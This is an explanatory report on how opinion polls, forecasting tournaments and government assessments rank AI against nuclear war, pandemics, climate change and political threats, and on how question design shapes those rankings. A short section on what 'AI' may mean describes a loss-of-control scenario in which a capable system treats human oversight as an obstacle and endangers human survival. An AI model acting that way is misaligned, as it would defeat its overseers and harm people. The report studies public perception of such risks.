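# How people rank AI against other catastrophic risks, and what the rankings do to policy

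## What does it mean to rank one catastrophic risk above another?

Catastrophic risks are possible events, such as a nuclear war or a severe pandemic, that could kill a large share of humanity. Nuclear weapons have been on lists of such risks since 1945, and artificial intelligence (AI) is a recent addition. Pollsters ask the public to compare AI with the older threats, forecasting researchers ask specialists similar questions, and governments commission their own assessments. The US Congress ordered one in 2022, which the research organisation RAND carried out. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

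Rankings of catastrophic risks differ partly because people disagree about the dangers and partly because the questions measure different things. Pollsters may ask which threat is most likely, which would do the most damage, which worries people most, or which the government should tackle first.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The minimum death toll for a catastrophe is a convention. Many forecasting studies set it at 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people today. The Forecasting Research Institute used this threshold in a 2022 tournament for specialists and superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the threshold in an interview,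 *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

This is a very high bar. The essay *The Extinction Tournament* points out that Genghis Khan's conquests and the Black Death each killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over a few decades, so it is unclear whether either would count. The five-year window also affects comparisons between threats, because a war or an epidemic can kill that fast, while deaths from a warming climate may build up too slowly to qualify. Willis and colleagues do include slow harms, and give the example of AI spreading gradually through critical infrastructure.

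Other definitions include much smaller events. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) cites a proposal to set the threshold at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed between 17 million and 100 million people, meets that threshold but not the forecasters', because it killed only 1–5% of the world's population. Congress's definition, in the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title, gives no number and covers events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. Under *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" from an advanced AI model begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The forecasters' threshold is about 16 million times higher in deaths, so two people who both call AI a catastrophic risk may mean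 very different things.

Extinction risk is the chance that humanity dies out or nearly does. The 2022 tournament counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Philosophers often prefer a wider term, existential risk, which also includes outcomes that leave people alive but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Willis and colleagues cite an example from the philosopher Toby Ord, a world locked under a totalitarian regime. In the U.S. Code, however, "existential risk" means only extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves rejects equating existential catastrophe with extinction, in part because humanity is bound to die out at some point anyway. A probability of extinction means little without a date, and forecasters usually give one, often 2100.

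### An invented example

Suppose three threats, A, B and C, face a world of 8 billion people over the next century. The numbers that follow are invented.

Threat A has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills 1 billion people, and no chance of causing extinction. Threat B has a 4.9% chance of killing 4 billion people and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, so its total chance of causing a catastrophe is 5%. Threat C has a 1% chance of killing 1 billion people and a 1% chance of causing extinction, for a total of 2%.

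| Invented threat | Chance of catastrophe, including extinction | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0% | 100 million |
| B | 5% | 0.1% | 204 million |
| C | 2% | 1% | 90 million |

Expected deaths are the death toll of each outcome times its probability, summed over all outcomes. For B that is 4.9% of 4 billion (196 million) plus 0.1% of 8 billion (8 million). For C it is 1% of 1 billion (10 million) plus 1% of 8 billion (80 million).

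Threat A is the most likely to cause a catastrophe, B has the highest expected deaths, and C is the most likely to cause extinction. So three people could accept every number in the table and still each rank a different threat first. Someone who also cares about the future generations that extinction would prevent may rank C first regardless of the other columns.

The order by expected deaths is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If C's chance of extinction were 2.5% instead of 1%, its expected deaths would rise to 210 million and it would overtake B, while remaining the least likely of the three to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can measure a difference that small for a threat without precedent. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling on the likelihood or consequences of an AI catastrophe.

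### Probability, severity, worry and priority

Surveys rarely ask for anything as precise as expected deaths. Their rankings usually order risks by one of four criteria.

Judged probability is how likely people think an event is. Judged severity is how bad they think it would be. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, for example, takes its main ranking from a question about each risk's "likely impact (severity)" in a survey of more than 1,300 experts from business, government, universities and civil society. Worry is a feeling, which pollsters tend to measure by asking how "concerned" people are. Priority is people's view of what a government should deal with first or spend the most on.

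The same respondents can rank risks differently depending on what they are asked. In April 2023 the polling firm YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and an act of God ranked third for likelihood but sixth for concern.

Psychologists found gaps of this kind long before anyone polled the public about AI. In *Worry and Risk Perception* (1998), Sjöberg reported only a weak correlation between worry and judged risk, even for the same hazard. Sjöberg's explanation was that judging a risk is a more intellectual task, while worry is an emotional reaction. *Consequences of perceived risk* (Sjöberg, 1999) reported that people's ratings of a risk mostly followed the probability of harm, so some trivial risks, such as catching a cold, scored as high as fatal ones. Their demand for risk reduction mostly followed how severe the harm would be. Customers buying home insurance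 showed the same pattern.

*Determinants of priority for risk reduction* gives probability a larger role. The study compared 122 members of the Society for Risk Analysis, a professional body, with 150 non-experts. In both groups, worry largely explained how much action people wanted, and worry depended heavily on judged probability, which the experts put lower. So the research does not settle how far probability drives priority, and findings about colds and home insurance may not apply to human extinction. It would still be a mistake to read a ranking by likelihood as a list of what people want their government to do.

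Priority also depends on whether anything can be done about a risk. Supervolcanic eruptions of the largest class happen about once in 15,000 years and could damage ecosystems worldwide, but Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent them. A person could rate that threat as very severe and still reasonably prefer to spend money elsewhere.

The U.S. Code requires separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences, where feasible. Willis and colleagues called the likelihood for AI deeply uncertain and gave no figure for it in their summary. Their overview chart arranges the threats by the geographic extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence, so it doesn't rank them by likelihood.

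The time horizon can change how risks rank, whichever measure a survey uses. In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI ranked 30th among risks for the next two years but fifth for the next ten, according to Arab News' *Geoeconomic confrontation tops global risks in 2026* (2026).

### The threats that AI competes with

Nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly, and billions more could starve if smoke from burning cities blocked enough sunlight to ruin harvests. Climate modellers disagree about how much smoke would rise, and ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

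Natural pandemics have killed enormous numbers of people, but ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how one could end humanity by itself. Pathogens engineered in a laboratory might be more dangerous than any natural one, though there is little evidence for estimating the chance of a release.

Climate change threatens people through heat, drought, flooding and hunger, and it may make other threats worse. Willis and colleagues consider 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic for some regions but not for the whole world. They put the chance of more than 4°C below 1%.

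Political dangers include corruption, authoritarian rule and world war. In the World Economic Forum's 2026 survey, geoeconomic confrontation and armed conflict between states were the top two risks for the year](https://). A world war could kill enough people to count as a catastrophe, whereas corruption and authoritarian rule do most of their harm by weakening or capturing institutions.

These categories overlap. YouGov listed nuclear weapons and world war as separate causes of extinction, although a world war would presumably be most likely to cause extinction through nuclear weapons. AI overlaps with other risks too. If a terrorist used an AI model to design a virus, the resulting disaster would fit two categories.

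### What people may mean by "AI"

A respondent who ticks "AI" may be thinking of any of several dangers. One is loss of control, in which people cannot stop a highly capable system from pursuing aims its developers did not intend. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle and destroy the conditions people need to live, out of indifference to their survival. Researchers link this danger to extinction more directly than any other danger from AI.

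Misuse means people causing harm with the help of AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a classification that divides malicious use into threats to digital, physical and political security. Examples are computer intrusions, weapons and propaganda, respectively. California's law applies both to misuse, when a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and to loss of control, when a model evades the control of its developer or user.

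AI could also damage jobs and politics, such as through mass unemployment or a flood of false information before an election. This damage could be very serious without coming near 800 million deaths. A person who expects to lose a job to AI may sincerely report strong concern about AI and still think extinction absurd. YouGov avoided this ambiguity by asking specifically about AI ending the human race. The World Economic Forum's category, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies", is broad enough to include all of these dangers](https://).

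### How surveys collect the answers

Pollsters can give respondents a closed list of threats to choose from, or ask an open question and let them name threats unprompted. A closed list can draw attention to dangers respondents would not otherwise have thought of, and they cannot pick a threat that the pollster left off. Open questions are better at measuring salience, which is how much an issue is on people's minds when they name problems or vote. YouGov drew up its list of nine threats partly from replies to an earlier open question, so the list depended less on the pollsters' own guesses.

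Rankings also depend on whether people rate each threat or choose among them. YouGov's respondents rated nine threats one at a time, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all of them. When people have to choose, a threat that many fear can rank low because few put it first.

A ranking also depends on who answers the poll. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses at random. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys. YouGov used an opt-in panel with a correction called sample matching, in which it drew a random sample from a large government survey and then found panel members who resembled the people in it. It also weighted the answers by age, education, past vote and other traits. These steps help only to the extent that volunteers think like other people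 with the same traits. This is a concern with AI because people who join online panels may use AI tools more than other people do, and YouGov found more concern about AI among frequent users than among people who never use it.

The margin of error measures how far a poll's result is likely to be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of 1,000 people and an answer near 50%, it is about 3 percentage points either way, meaning that about 95 out of 100 such samples would give a figure within 3 points of the true one. For a subgroup of 200 people, it is about 7 points. Small gaps in a ranking therefore deserve little weight. Pandemics ranked above climate change in YouGov's order of concern by 53% to 52%, and a repeat of the poll could easily have reversed them. The margin does not include errors from poor wording or from an unusual set of volunteers.

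## Where does the public place AI among the threats it fears?

In recent surveys, the public ranks AI around the middle of its list of threats. When YouGov asked Americans what could end humanity, nuclear war ranked far above AI, and climate change ranks above AI in most surveys. But AI has climbed in several rankings since 2021, and in 2026 it ranked third in a survey of Americans' fears.

### Possible causes of human extinction

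The most direct comparison comes from YouGov (2025), which surveyed 1,128 adult US citizens from its opt-in panel from 14 to 16 August 2025. It showed them a list of 11 threats and asked which, "if any, do you think are the most likely to cause human extinction?" Respondents could pick up to three.

| Possible cause of extinction | All adults | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
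| Nuclear war | 55% | 61% | 54% | 50% | 56% |
| Climate change | 34% | 49% | 40% | 25% | 26% |
| A pandemic | 26% | 20% | 29% | 24% | 31% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% | 13% | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| Robots or AI | 16% | 21% | 18% | 15% | 11% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% | 13% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% | 9% | 14% | 14% | 9% |
| The bees dying out | 11% | 8% | 8% | 14% | 15% |

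Solar flares, zombies and aliens each got 7% or less, and 10% of respondents didn't know.

AI came fifth in the poll. Its one-point lead over volcanoes and tsunamis is too small to be meaningful given the 3.8-point margin of error, but the six-point gap between AI and an asteroid is probably real.

AI ranks third among people under 30 and seventh among people over 65. These groups are small (293 and 216 respondents), and among the under-30s AI leads pandemics by only one point. The ten-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups in the share picking AI is only slightly larger than chance would often produce, but the share falls steadily across all four age groups, so the pattern is probably more than noise. The youngest group was also the most likely to claim a great deal of understanding of what AI is (34%, against 5% of the oldest), so unfamiliarity doesn't obviously explain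 their answers. Six percent of them picked a zombie apocalypse, so some may not have been entirely serious.

Many of the 84% who did not put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction evidently still have a low opinion of it. In the same poll, 58% of respondents thought AI had already had a negative effect on job security, and 41% thought the same about American democracy.

YouGov does not appear to have repeated the question in 2026. It asked 2,177 adult citizens a broader one between 18 February and 1 March of that year, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology", which could mean nuclear weapons as well as AI, would end the human race. Many more were concerned about other harms from technology, such as misinformation (84%) and loss of privacy (83%). After a round of public warnings in September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*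 (2026) put concern about AI as a threat to human survival at 73%, but a figure for AI alone cannot show how it ranks against other threats.

### What Americans say they are afraid of

Chapman University in California surveys Americans each year about their fears, from nuclear attack to sharks, and publishes the share who are "afraid or very afraid" of each. In 2025, 1,015 people answered online between 24 March and 8 April, according to the university's *CSAF Wave 11 Methodology Report* (2025).

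Only one of the 67 fears in Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025) mentions AI. That fear, AI replacing people in the workforce, ranked 17th at 49.2%, up from 46.8% in Chapman's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024).

The next wave, in April 2026, had 1,221 participants. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, and fear of AI harming the economy ranked seventh. This was the first time AI had entered the top ten. The 2026 percentages below are from Karapaia's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), a Japanese news report on the university's October announcement.

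| Top ten fears in 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% | 61.1% | −8.0 |
| The US in another world war | 55.3% | 58.0% | +2.7 |
| AI harming politics | not listed | 51.9% | – |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% | 51.8% | −7.1 |
| A loved one dying | 55.3% | 50.6% | −4.7 |
| Economic or financial collapse | 58.2% | 50.6% | −7.6 |
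| AI harming the economy | not listed | 49.7% | – |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% | 48.9% | −3.8 |
| Biological warfare | 52.3% | 48.2% | −4.1 |
| A terrorist attack | 49.9% | 47.3% | −2.6 |

Only 2.2 points separate third place from seventh, so a second sample could easily have produced a different order. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, a Futurism article (Tangermann, 2026), bases its headline on comparing fear of AI harming politics with fear of a loved one's serious illness. The two differ by a tenth of a percentage point, or about one respondent.

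Neither of the AI items in the top ten describes a catastrophe on the scale that forecasters study. AI's third place in Chapman's survey and fifth place in YouGov's therefore measure different things, and the Chapman ranking is weak evidence of how people view the risk of extinction.

### Why AI rose in the 2026 ranking

Part of the rise comes from a change in the list of fears. In 2025 the list had only one item on AI, about jobs. By 2026 the researchers had added items on politics, the economy, the environment and personal relationships. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) reports that all five made the top 25. The additions gave AI more chances of a high rank, and they covered harms that more people feared.

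Only the jobs item can be compared between the two years, and its score did not rise. It finished outside the top ten in 2026, so it scored at most 47.3%, the score of the item in tenth place. That maximum is about two points below the jobs item's 2025 score, a difference within the margin of error.

The rest of AI's rise in the ranking came from a decline in older fears. Eight of the top ten items in 2026 were also on the 2025 list, and seven of those eight scored lower in 2026. If everything else had kept its 2025 score, AI harming politics, at 51.9%, would have ranked 13th, and AI harming the economy 18th. In a statement that Tangermann quotes, Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac similarly warns that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story" because many fears fell.

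It is not clear why so many fears fell at once. People had no obvious reason to fear a relative's death less in 2026, so the drop may reflect who took part or how they used the answer scale. Fear of corrupt officials also fell by eight points in Chapman's survey, yet a Gallup poll found that more Americans than ever believed corruption was common (Vigers, 2026, *Record-High 89% in U.S. Say Government Corruption Widespread*). Gallup asked a different question, however, and people may have grown less afraid of corruption even while believing it is common.

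General concern about AI was also fairly flat over this period. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. It had jumped earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. So the Chapman ranking is good evidence that about half of Americans fear what AI could do to politics and the economy, but poor evidence that their fear grew between 2025 and 2026.

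### Rankings outside the United States

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) provides better evidence that AI has risen, because its survey kept nearly the same list of threats for several years. Pollsters used online panels to question 11,099 people in November 2025, about 1,000 in each of 11 countries: the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), Brazil, China, India and South Africa.

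Respondents considered 32 risks, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence". The first question was "How great a risk do the following things pose to your country?" The other four covered how soon each risk was likely to happen, how much damage it would do, whether it would grow over the next year and how prepared the country was. The index adds the five average scores with equal weight and rescales the total to a range of 0 to 100.

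In the G7, AI rose from 29th place in 2021 to 17th in 2025. Across Brazil, China, India and South Africa, it rose from 23rd to 18th. The AI item had the same label in both years, which makes these rises easier to interpret than the one in Chapman's survey. Ranks are relative, however, and AI gained some of its places in the G7 because other risks fell, above all a future pandemic. The organisers advise caution about the results from China, where people may not feel free to give their opinions.

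The polling firm Ipsos covers more countries but asks about a narrower danger from AI. Ipsos (2025) surveyed 23,586 adults in 30 countries, by interview and online questionnaire, between 19 September and 3 October 2025. It asked them whether each of a series of events was a real threat in the next twelve months. The AI event was a defence system becoming "a threat to humanity by breaking free of human control".

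| Threat | Share calling it real, average of 30 countries, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Disinformation | 77% |
| Hacking for fraud or espionage | 77% |
| A nuclear, biological or chemical attack somewhere in the world | 72% |
| Natural disasters | 67% |
| A terrorist attack | 66% |
| A violation of personal or family safety | 62% |
| An AI defence system escaping human control | 62% |
| Violent conflict between ethnic or minority groups | 61% |
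| A major health epidemic | 60% |
| Armed conflict with another country | 52% |

This is the only one of these rankings that asks specifically about loss of control, and 62% is a large share for an event that has never happened. Ipsos (2026) reports that the figure rose to 66% a year later and describes the fear as one of the fastest-growing in the survey. At 66%, it would have tied with terrorism in the 2025 table. Calling something a real threat is a weak commitment, though, because people could say it about every item, and most of them did so for most items.

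GLOBSEC (2026), a Slovak think tank, commissioned polling in 14 countries in May 2026, 12 of them in the European Union or the United Kingdom. Its report covers perceived threats and AI in separate chapters, so it is less useful for ranking AI against other threats than the Ipsos and Munich surveys. Both of those surveys cover several European countries, Japan and India, and Ipsos also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand.

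Neither survey includes a low-income country, which leaves a large gap. Even in middle-income countries such as Indonesia and Peru, Ipsos's respondents are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population. Ipsos describes them as the more "connected" part of society, which is the part most likely to have come across AI.

The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, reaches low-income countries, including Chad and Somalia. The 2026 edition surveyed 140,000 people in around 140 countries (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026). But AI is not among the ten hazards in *The Quiet Hazards* (Lloyd's Register Foundation, 2026). Interviewers asked people how worried they were that each hazard "could cause you serious harm". Traffic accidents came first, followed by prolonged severe weather such as drought, which worried 71%.

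The same report shows why rankings from rich countries may not hold in poor ones. In low-income countries, 60% of workers worried about harm from their work, compared with 35% in high-income countries. People who face more immediate dangers might rank AI lower, or they might worry about it just as much. No recent survey appears to have ranked AI against other threats in low-income countries, so there is no way to tell which.

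### AI and its rivals

The table below compares AI with the older catastrophic threats. Only figures within the same row are comparable, since each survey measures something different.

| Survey | AI | Nuclear weapons or world war | Pandemic | Biological weapons | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, US, August 2025: likely cause of extinction | 16% | 55% | 26% | not listed | 34% |
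| Chapman University, US, spring 2025: afraid | 49.2% (jobs) | 48.0–55.3% | 45.2% | 52.3% | 48.8% |
| Chapman's April 2026 wave, from Karapaia: afraid | 51.9% (politics), 49.7% (economy) | 58.0% (world war) | outside top ten | 48.2% | outside top ten |
| Ipsos, 30 countries, autumn 2025: real threat | 62% | 72% (any nuclear, biological or chemical attack) | 60% | same item as nuclear | not listed |
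| Munich Security Conference, G7, November 2025: rank among 32 risks | 17th | 23rd | 24th | 25th | 6th |
| Munich Security Conference, Brazil, China, India and South Africa, November 2025: rank among 32 risks | 18th | 26th | 14th | 21st | top three |

### Nuclear weapons and war

Nuclear war led AI by 39 points on YouGov's extinction question, and at least half of every age group picked nuclear war. The gap nearly disappears on Chapman's 2025 list, where 49.2% feared AI replacing workers, while 53.7% feared the use of nuclear weapons by Russia, 49.8% by North Korea and 48.0% by Iran.

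Fear of another world war rose from sixth place in 2025 to second in 2026. Karapaia reports that Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, sees the conflict with Iran as a possible reason. Yet the fear that Iran would use nuclear weapons stayed outside the top ten, just ahead of the fear that AI would replace people at work, according to Marketplace.

In the Munich index, AI ranks above nuclear weapons in both groups of countries. This does not mean that people there think AI would do more damage, because severity is only one of the five questions and respondents had to think about their own country. A nuclear attack could score near the top for damage and still rank low overall because people consider it distant. The use of nuclear weapons ranked 23rd in the G7 in both 2021 and 2025, even though Russia invaded Ukraine in between.

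Ipsos's respondents put a nuclear, biological or chemical attack ten points above an AI system escaping control, though the same release also gives 69% for the attack, which would make the gap seven points. The comparison favours the attack because that item covers three kinds of weapon and an event anywhere in the world.

### Pandemics and biological weapons

More Americans expect extinction from a pandemic (26%) than from AI (16%). But they seem to fear deliberate biological attack more than disease in general. In Chapman's 2025 list, biological warfare scored 52.3% and a new pandemic or major epidemic 45.2%, with AI replacing workers about midway between them. In 2026, the two leading AI fears both scored higher than biological warfare, the one about politics by 3.7 points and the one about the economy by 1.5. Much of that result comes from a drop in fear of biological warfare, which fell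 to 48.2% after holding at about 52% in 2024 and 2025.

In the G7, AI has overtaken pandemics mainly because people now worry less about pandemics. A future pandemic ranked sixth among the risks in the Munich index in 2021, during COVID-19, and 24th in 2025. Ipsos recorded a similar decline. In 2020, 79% of people in the 20 countries it has surveyed every year called a major epidemic a real threat. In 2025, 60% did across 30 countries. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa as a group, a future pandemic still ranks four places above AI.

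None of these surveys includes an item on an engineered pandemic. "A pandemic" leaves the origin open, and "biological warfare" suggests an attack by a state, so neither specifically covers a terrorist group with a new virus or a laboratory accident. Specialists often treat engineered pathogens as the main biological threat to humanity, but there is no direct public ranking to compare with their views.

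### Climate change

About twice as many people chose climate change as chose AI on YouGov's question. The political split was unusually wide, though, and more Republicans chose AI (18%) than climate change (12%). In Chapman's 2025 survey, global warming and climate change scored 48.8%, about level with AI replacing workers. By April 2026, climate change had fallen well behind the two leading AI fears but was still slightly ahead of AI replacing people at work.

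AI's lead over climate change in that survey is an American result and has no parallel in the Munich index. In the G7, climate change fell from first to sixth between 2021 and 2025 but still ranked 11 places above AI. In Brazil, China, India and South Africa as a group, environmental risks have held the top places throughout.

Global concern about climate change is at a record high. Three-quarters of people consider it a very or somewhat serious threat to their country, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high*. But that concern has become less intense in high-income countries. Most rankings that include AI come from those countries, so they probably understate how far climate change leads AI worldwide.

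### Political dangers

Corrupt officials have topped Chapman's list of fears for eleven years in a row. Fear of them fell in 2026 but was still more than nine percentage points above fear of AI harming politics. Far fewer people fear other political dangers. In 2025, 45.3% of Americans feared widespread civil unrest and 36.1% feared a violent overthrow of the government, both smaller shares than feared AI taking jobs.

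The Munich index has a similar spread. In the G7, disinformation from enemies was among the three most serious risks, while AI came 17th and a breakdown of democracy 22nd. Disinformation also shared first place in the 2025 Ipsos survey. In the Lowy Institute's *2026 Report* (2026), 59% of Australians called the spread of authoritarian government a critical threat to their country's vital interests over the next ten years, ten points more than said the same of North Korea's nuclear programme.

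In the World Risk Poll, one in ten Americans named politics as the greatest risk to their daily safety, and no country had a higher share (Vigers, 2026, *Americans Lead World in Viewing Politics as Risk to Safety*). This may help explain why more respondents in Chapman's survey feared the AI item about politics than any other AI item. Respondents who fear that AI will harm the political process could be worried mainly about the technology or mainly about the people who would use it, and the percentage includes both groups.

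## How far does AI's place depend on how the question is asked?

The format of a question has a large effect on the percentage of people who choose AI and a smaller effect on AI's rank. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In the same month, Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, estimated that 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction. These results can both be right because YouGov let people express concern about any number of threats, while Rethink Priorities made them choose one. AI ranked outside the top four in both polls.

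Most of the polls in this section date from 2022 to 2024, so they are poor guides to current opinion. They are still useful for comparing methods, but the pollsters mostly questioned different people at different times, which makes the effect of question format hard to isolate.

### Rating each threat or choosing one

YouGov's poll allows one direct comparison because it asked the same 1,000 people two questions about each of nine threats. They first judged how likely the threat was to end humanity. Those who did not call it impossible then said how concerned they were about it.

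AI ranked fifth for concern, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. For likelihood it ranked seventh, at 44%, ahead of only a global inability to have children (36%) and an alien invasion (25%). An asteroid impact and an act of God ranked below AI for concern but above it for likelihood, possibly because the likelihood question had no time limit. A person can be nearly certain that a large asteroid will hit the Earth one day without being concerned about it.

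Rethink Priorities did set time limits. It estimated that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. Both figures are far below YouGov's 44%, but part of the gap may come from the answer scales, since YouGov counted everyone who chose "somewhat likely" or above.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people may use it to mean that an outcome is probable, that it would be terrible or that they feel anxious about it. When it asked people in its own poll how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72% said only a little or not at all. So YouGov's 46% probably includes many people who rarely think about AI.

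Naming a threat also seems to raise concern. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Yet 66% were then concerned about nuclear weapons ending it, which is inconsistent because that concern includes concern about humanity ending. YouGov describes this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. The effect could raise concern about any threat on the list, so it may distort the level of concern more than the order of the threats.

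The order of the questions mattered less than critics had expected. In an earlier poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov asked about AI ending humanity only after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which some people objected would push answers upwards. The second poll moved that question later and added the eight other threats, but the share concerned about AI was 46% both times. However, YouGov changed several things at once, and their effects could have cancelled out.

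Rethink Priorities' question was the least favorable to AI. Among the 2,444 adults who answered, nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change, and AI came last of the five named threats. Because only first choices counted, pandemics got just 8%, although 53% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about a pandemic ending humanity.

In a forced choice, AI's score also depends on what people think of the other threats. Rethink Priorities estimated that 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats would pick AI. Republicans were far less likely to pick climate change, and some of their choices seem to have gone to AI instead. These figures alone therefore don't show that Republicans considered AI more dangerous than Democrats did.

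### Naming threats without a list

Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave respondents no list of risks to choose from. Between 31 July and 2 August 2024, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They sorted the replies into categories with a language model, checked its work by hand, and weighted the results to match the adult population.

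They compared their results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which British respondents could pick up to three threats from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Named without a list, 2024 | Picked from YouGov's list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

AI was last of these five threats in both polls, but its percentage was nearly twice as high when respondents chose from a list. The real difference is probably larger, because most of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two each. By a rough calculation, AI received about 3% of all answers in the open survey and 8% or 9% in the closed one.

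Elsey and Moss offer two explanations, which they call speculative. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone mentions it, and then find it plausible. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, and that fear would ease if the pollster had already listed AI.

Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll provides a little evidence for the second explanation. Respondents guessed what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. People sometimes attribute to others a view they are reluctant to admit to, but these respondents may just have overestimated how worried others were.

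The crowding effect appears in open questions too. Supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI. Elsey and Moss suggest this may be because these supporters named climate change less often, which left room for another answer.

### How the threats are grouped

Researchers have to group the answers to an open question, and how they do so can change which risk comes first. In Elsey and Moss's results, 58% of people named climate change and 42% named nuclear weapons, with general references to war counted separately. When Elsey and Moss merged war with nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 75% of people had named something in the combined category, compared with 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together.

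A closed list that puts AI in a broad category can completely hide how people rank it. YouGov's *Human extinction 2022* (2022) asked 1,747 British adults whether humanity was more likely to be ended by technology, such as AI or nuclear weaponry, or by an environmental cause, such as climate change or an asteroid. More chose an environmental cause (51%) than technology (27%), but the poll doesn't show how many of the 27% had AI in mind.

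Splitting a category has the opposite effect, as it did when Chapman University added more fears about AI to its list in 2026.

### Why stated probabilities mislead

Asking for a number lets people give each threat any probability they like, which seems to avoid these problems. But the numbers are hard to interpret.

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. From their answers, it estimated that the most common answer among all US adults would be about 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%, and that about 13% of adults would answer zero.

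These figures differ so much because many people give a very low number, while a minority give very high ones that pull up the mean. The median is about 15%, meaning half the population would give that answer or a lower one. A journalist could accurately report either that the average American sees a one-in-four chance of extinction from AI or that the most common answer is one in a hundred. Rethink Priorities recommends publishing the whole distribution instead of a single figure.

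The way people enter their answers also matters. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (AI Impacts, 2024) polled about 570 Americans on the chance that very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, would cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. The overall median was 11%, but people who used buttons gave much lower answers. Two of the buttons read "less than 1%" and "1–5%", and the researchers think seeing these options made low answers more acceptable.

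Respondents then read a short argument that AI was dangerous and gave the probability again. One rated the argument four out of five for persuasiveness but cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. AI Impacts describes the poll as small and casual, but answers like this suggest that some people had no settled probability in mind.

### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute added a survey of the public to its 2022 tournament. Karger describes the survey in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. The institute first asked several hundred people, recruited through the online platform Prolific, to estimate risks as percentages. Their median estimates for the period to 2100 were 5% for human extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

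The same group then answered again in a different format, filling in the X in "1 in X" after seeing events with known odds. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X" with reference events | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
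| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government might make AI its highest priority if it took the first figure literally, but could reasonably ignore AI if it took the second literally.

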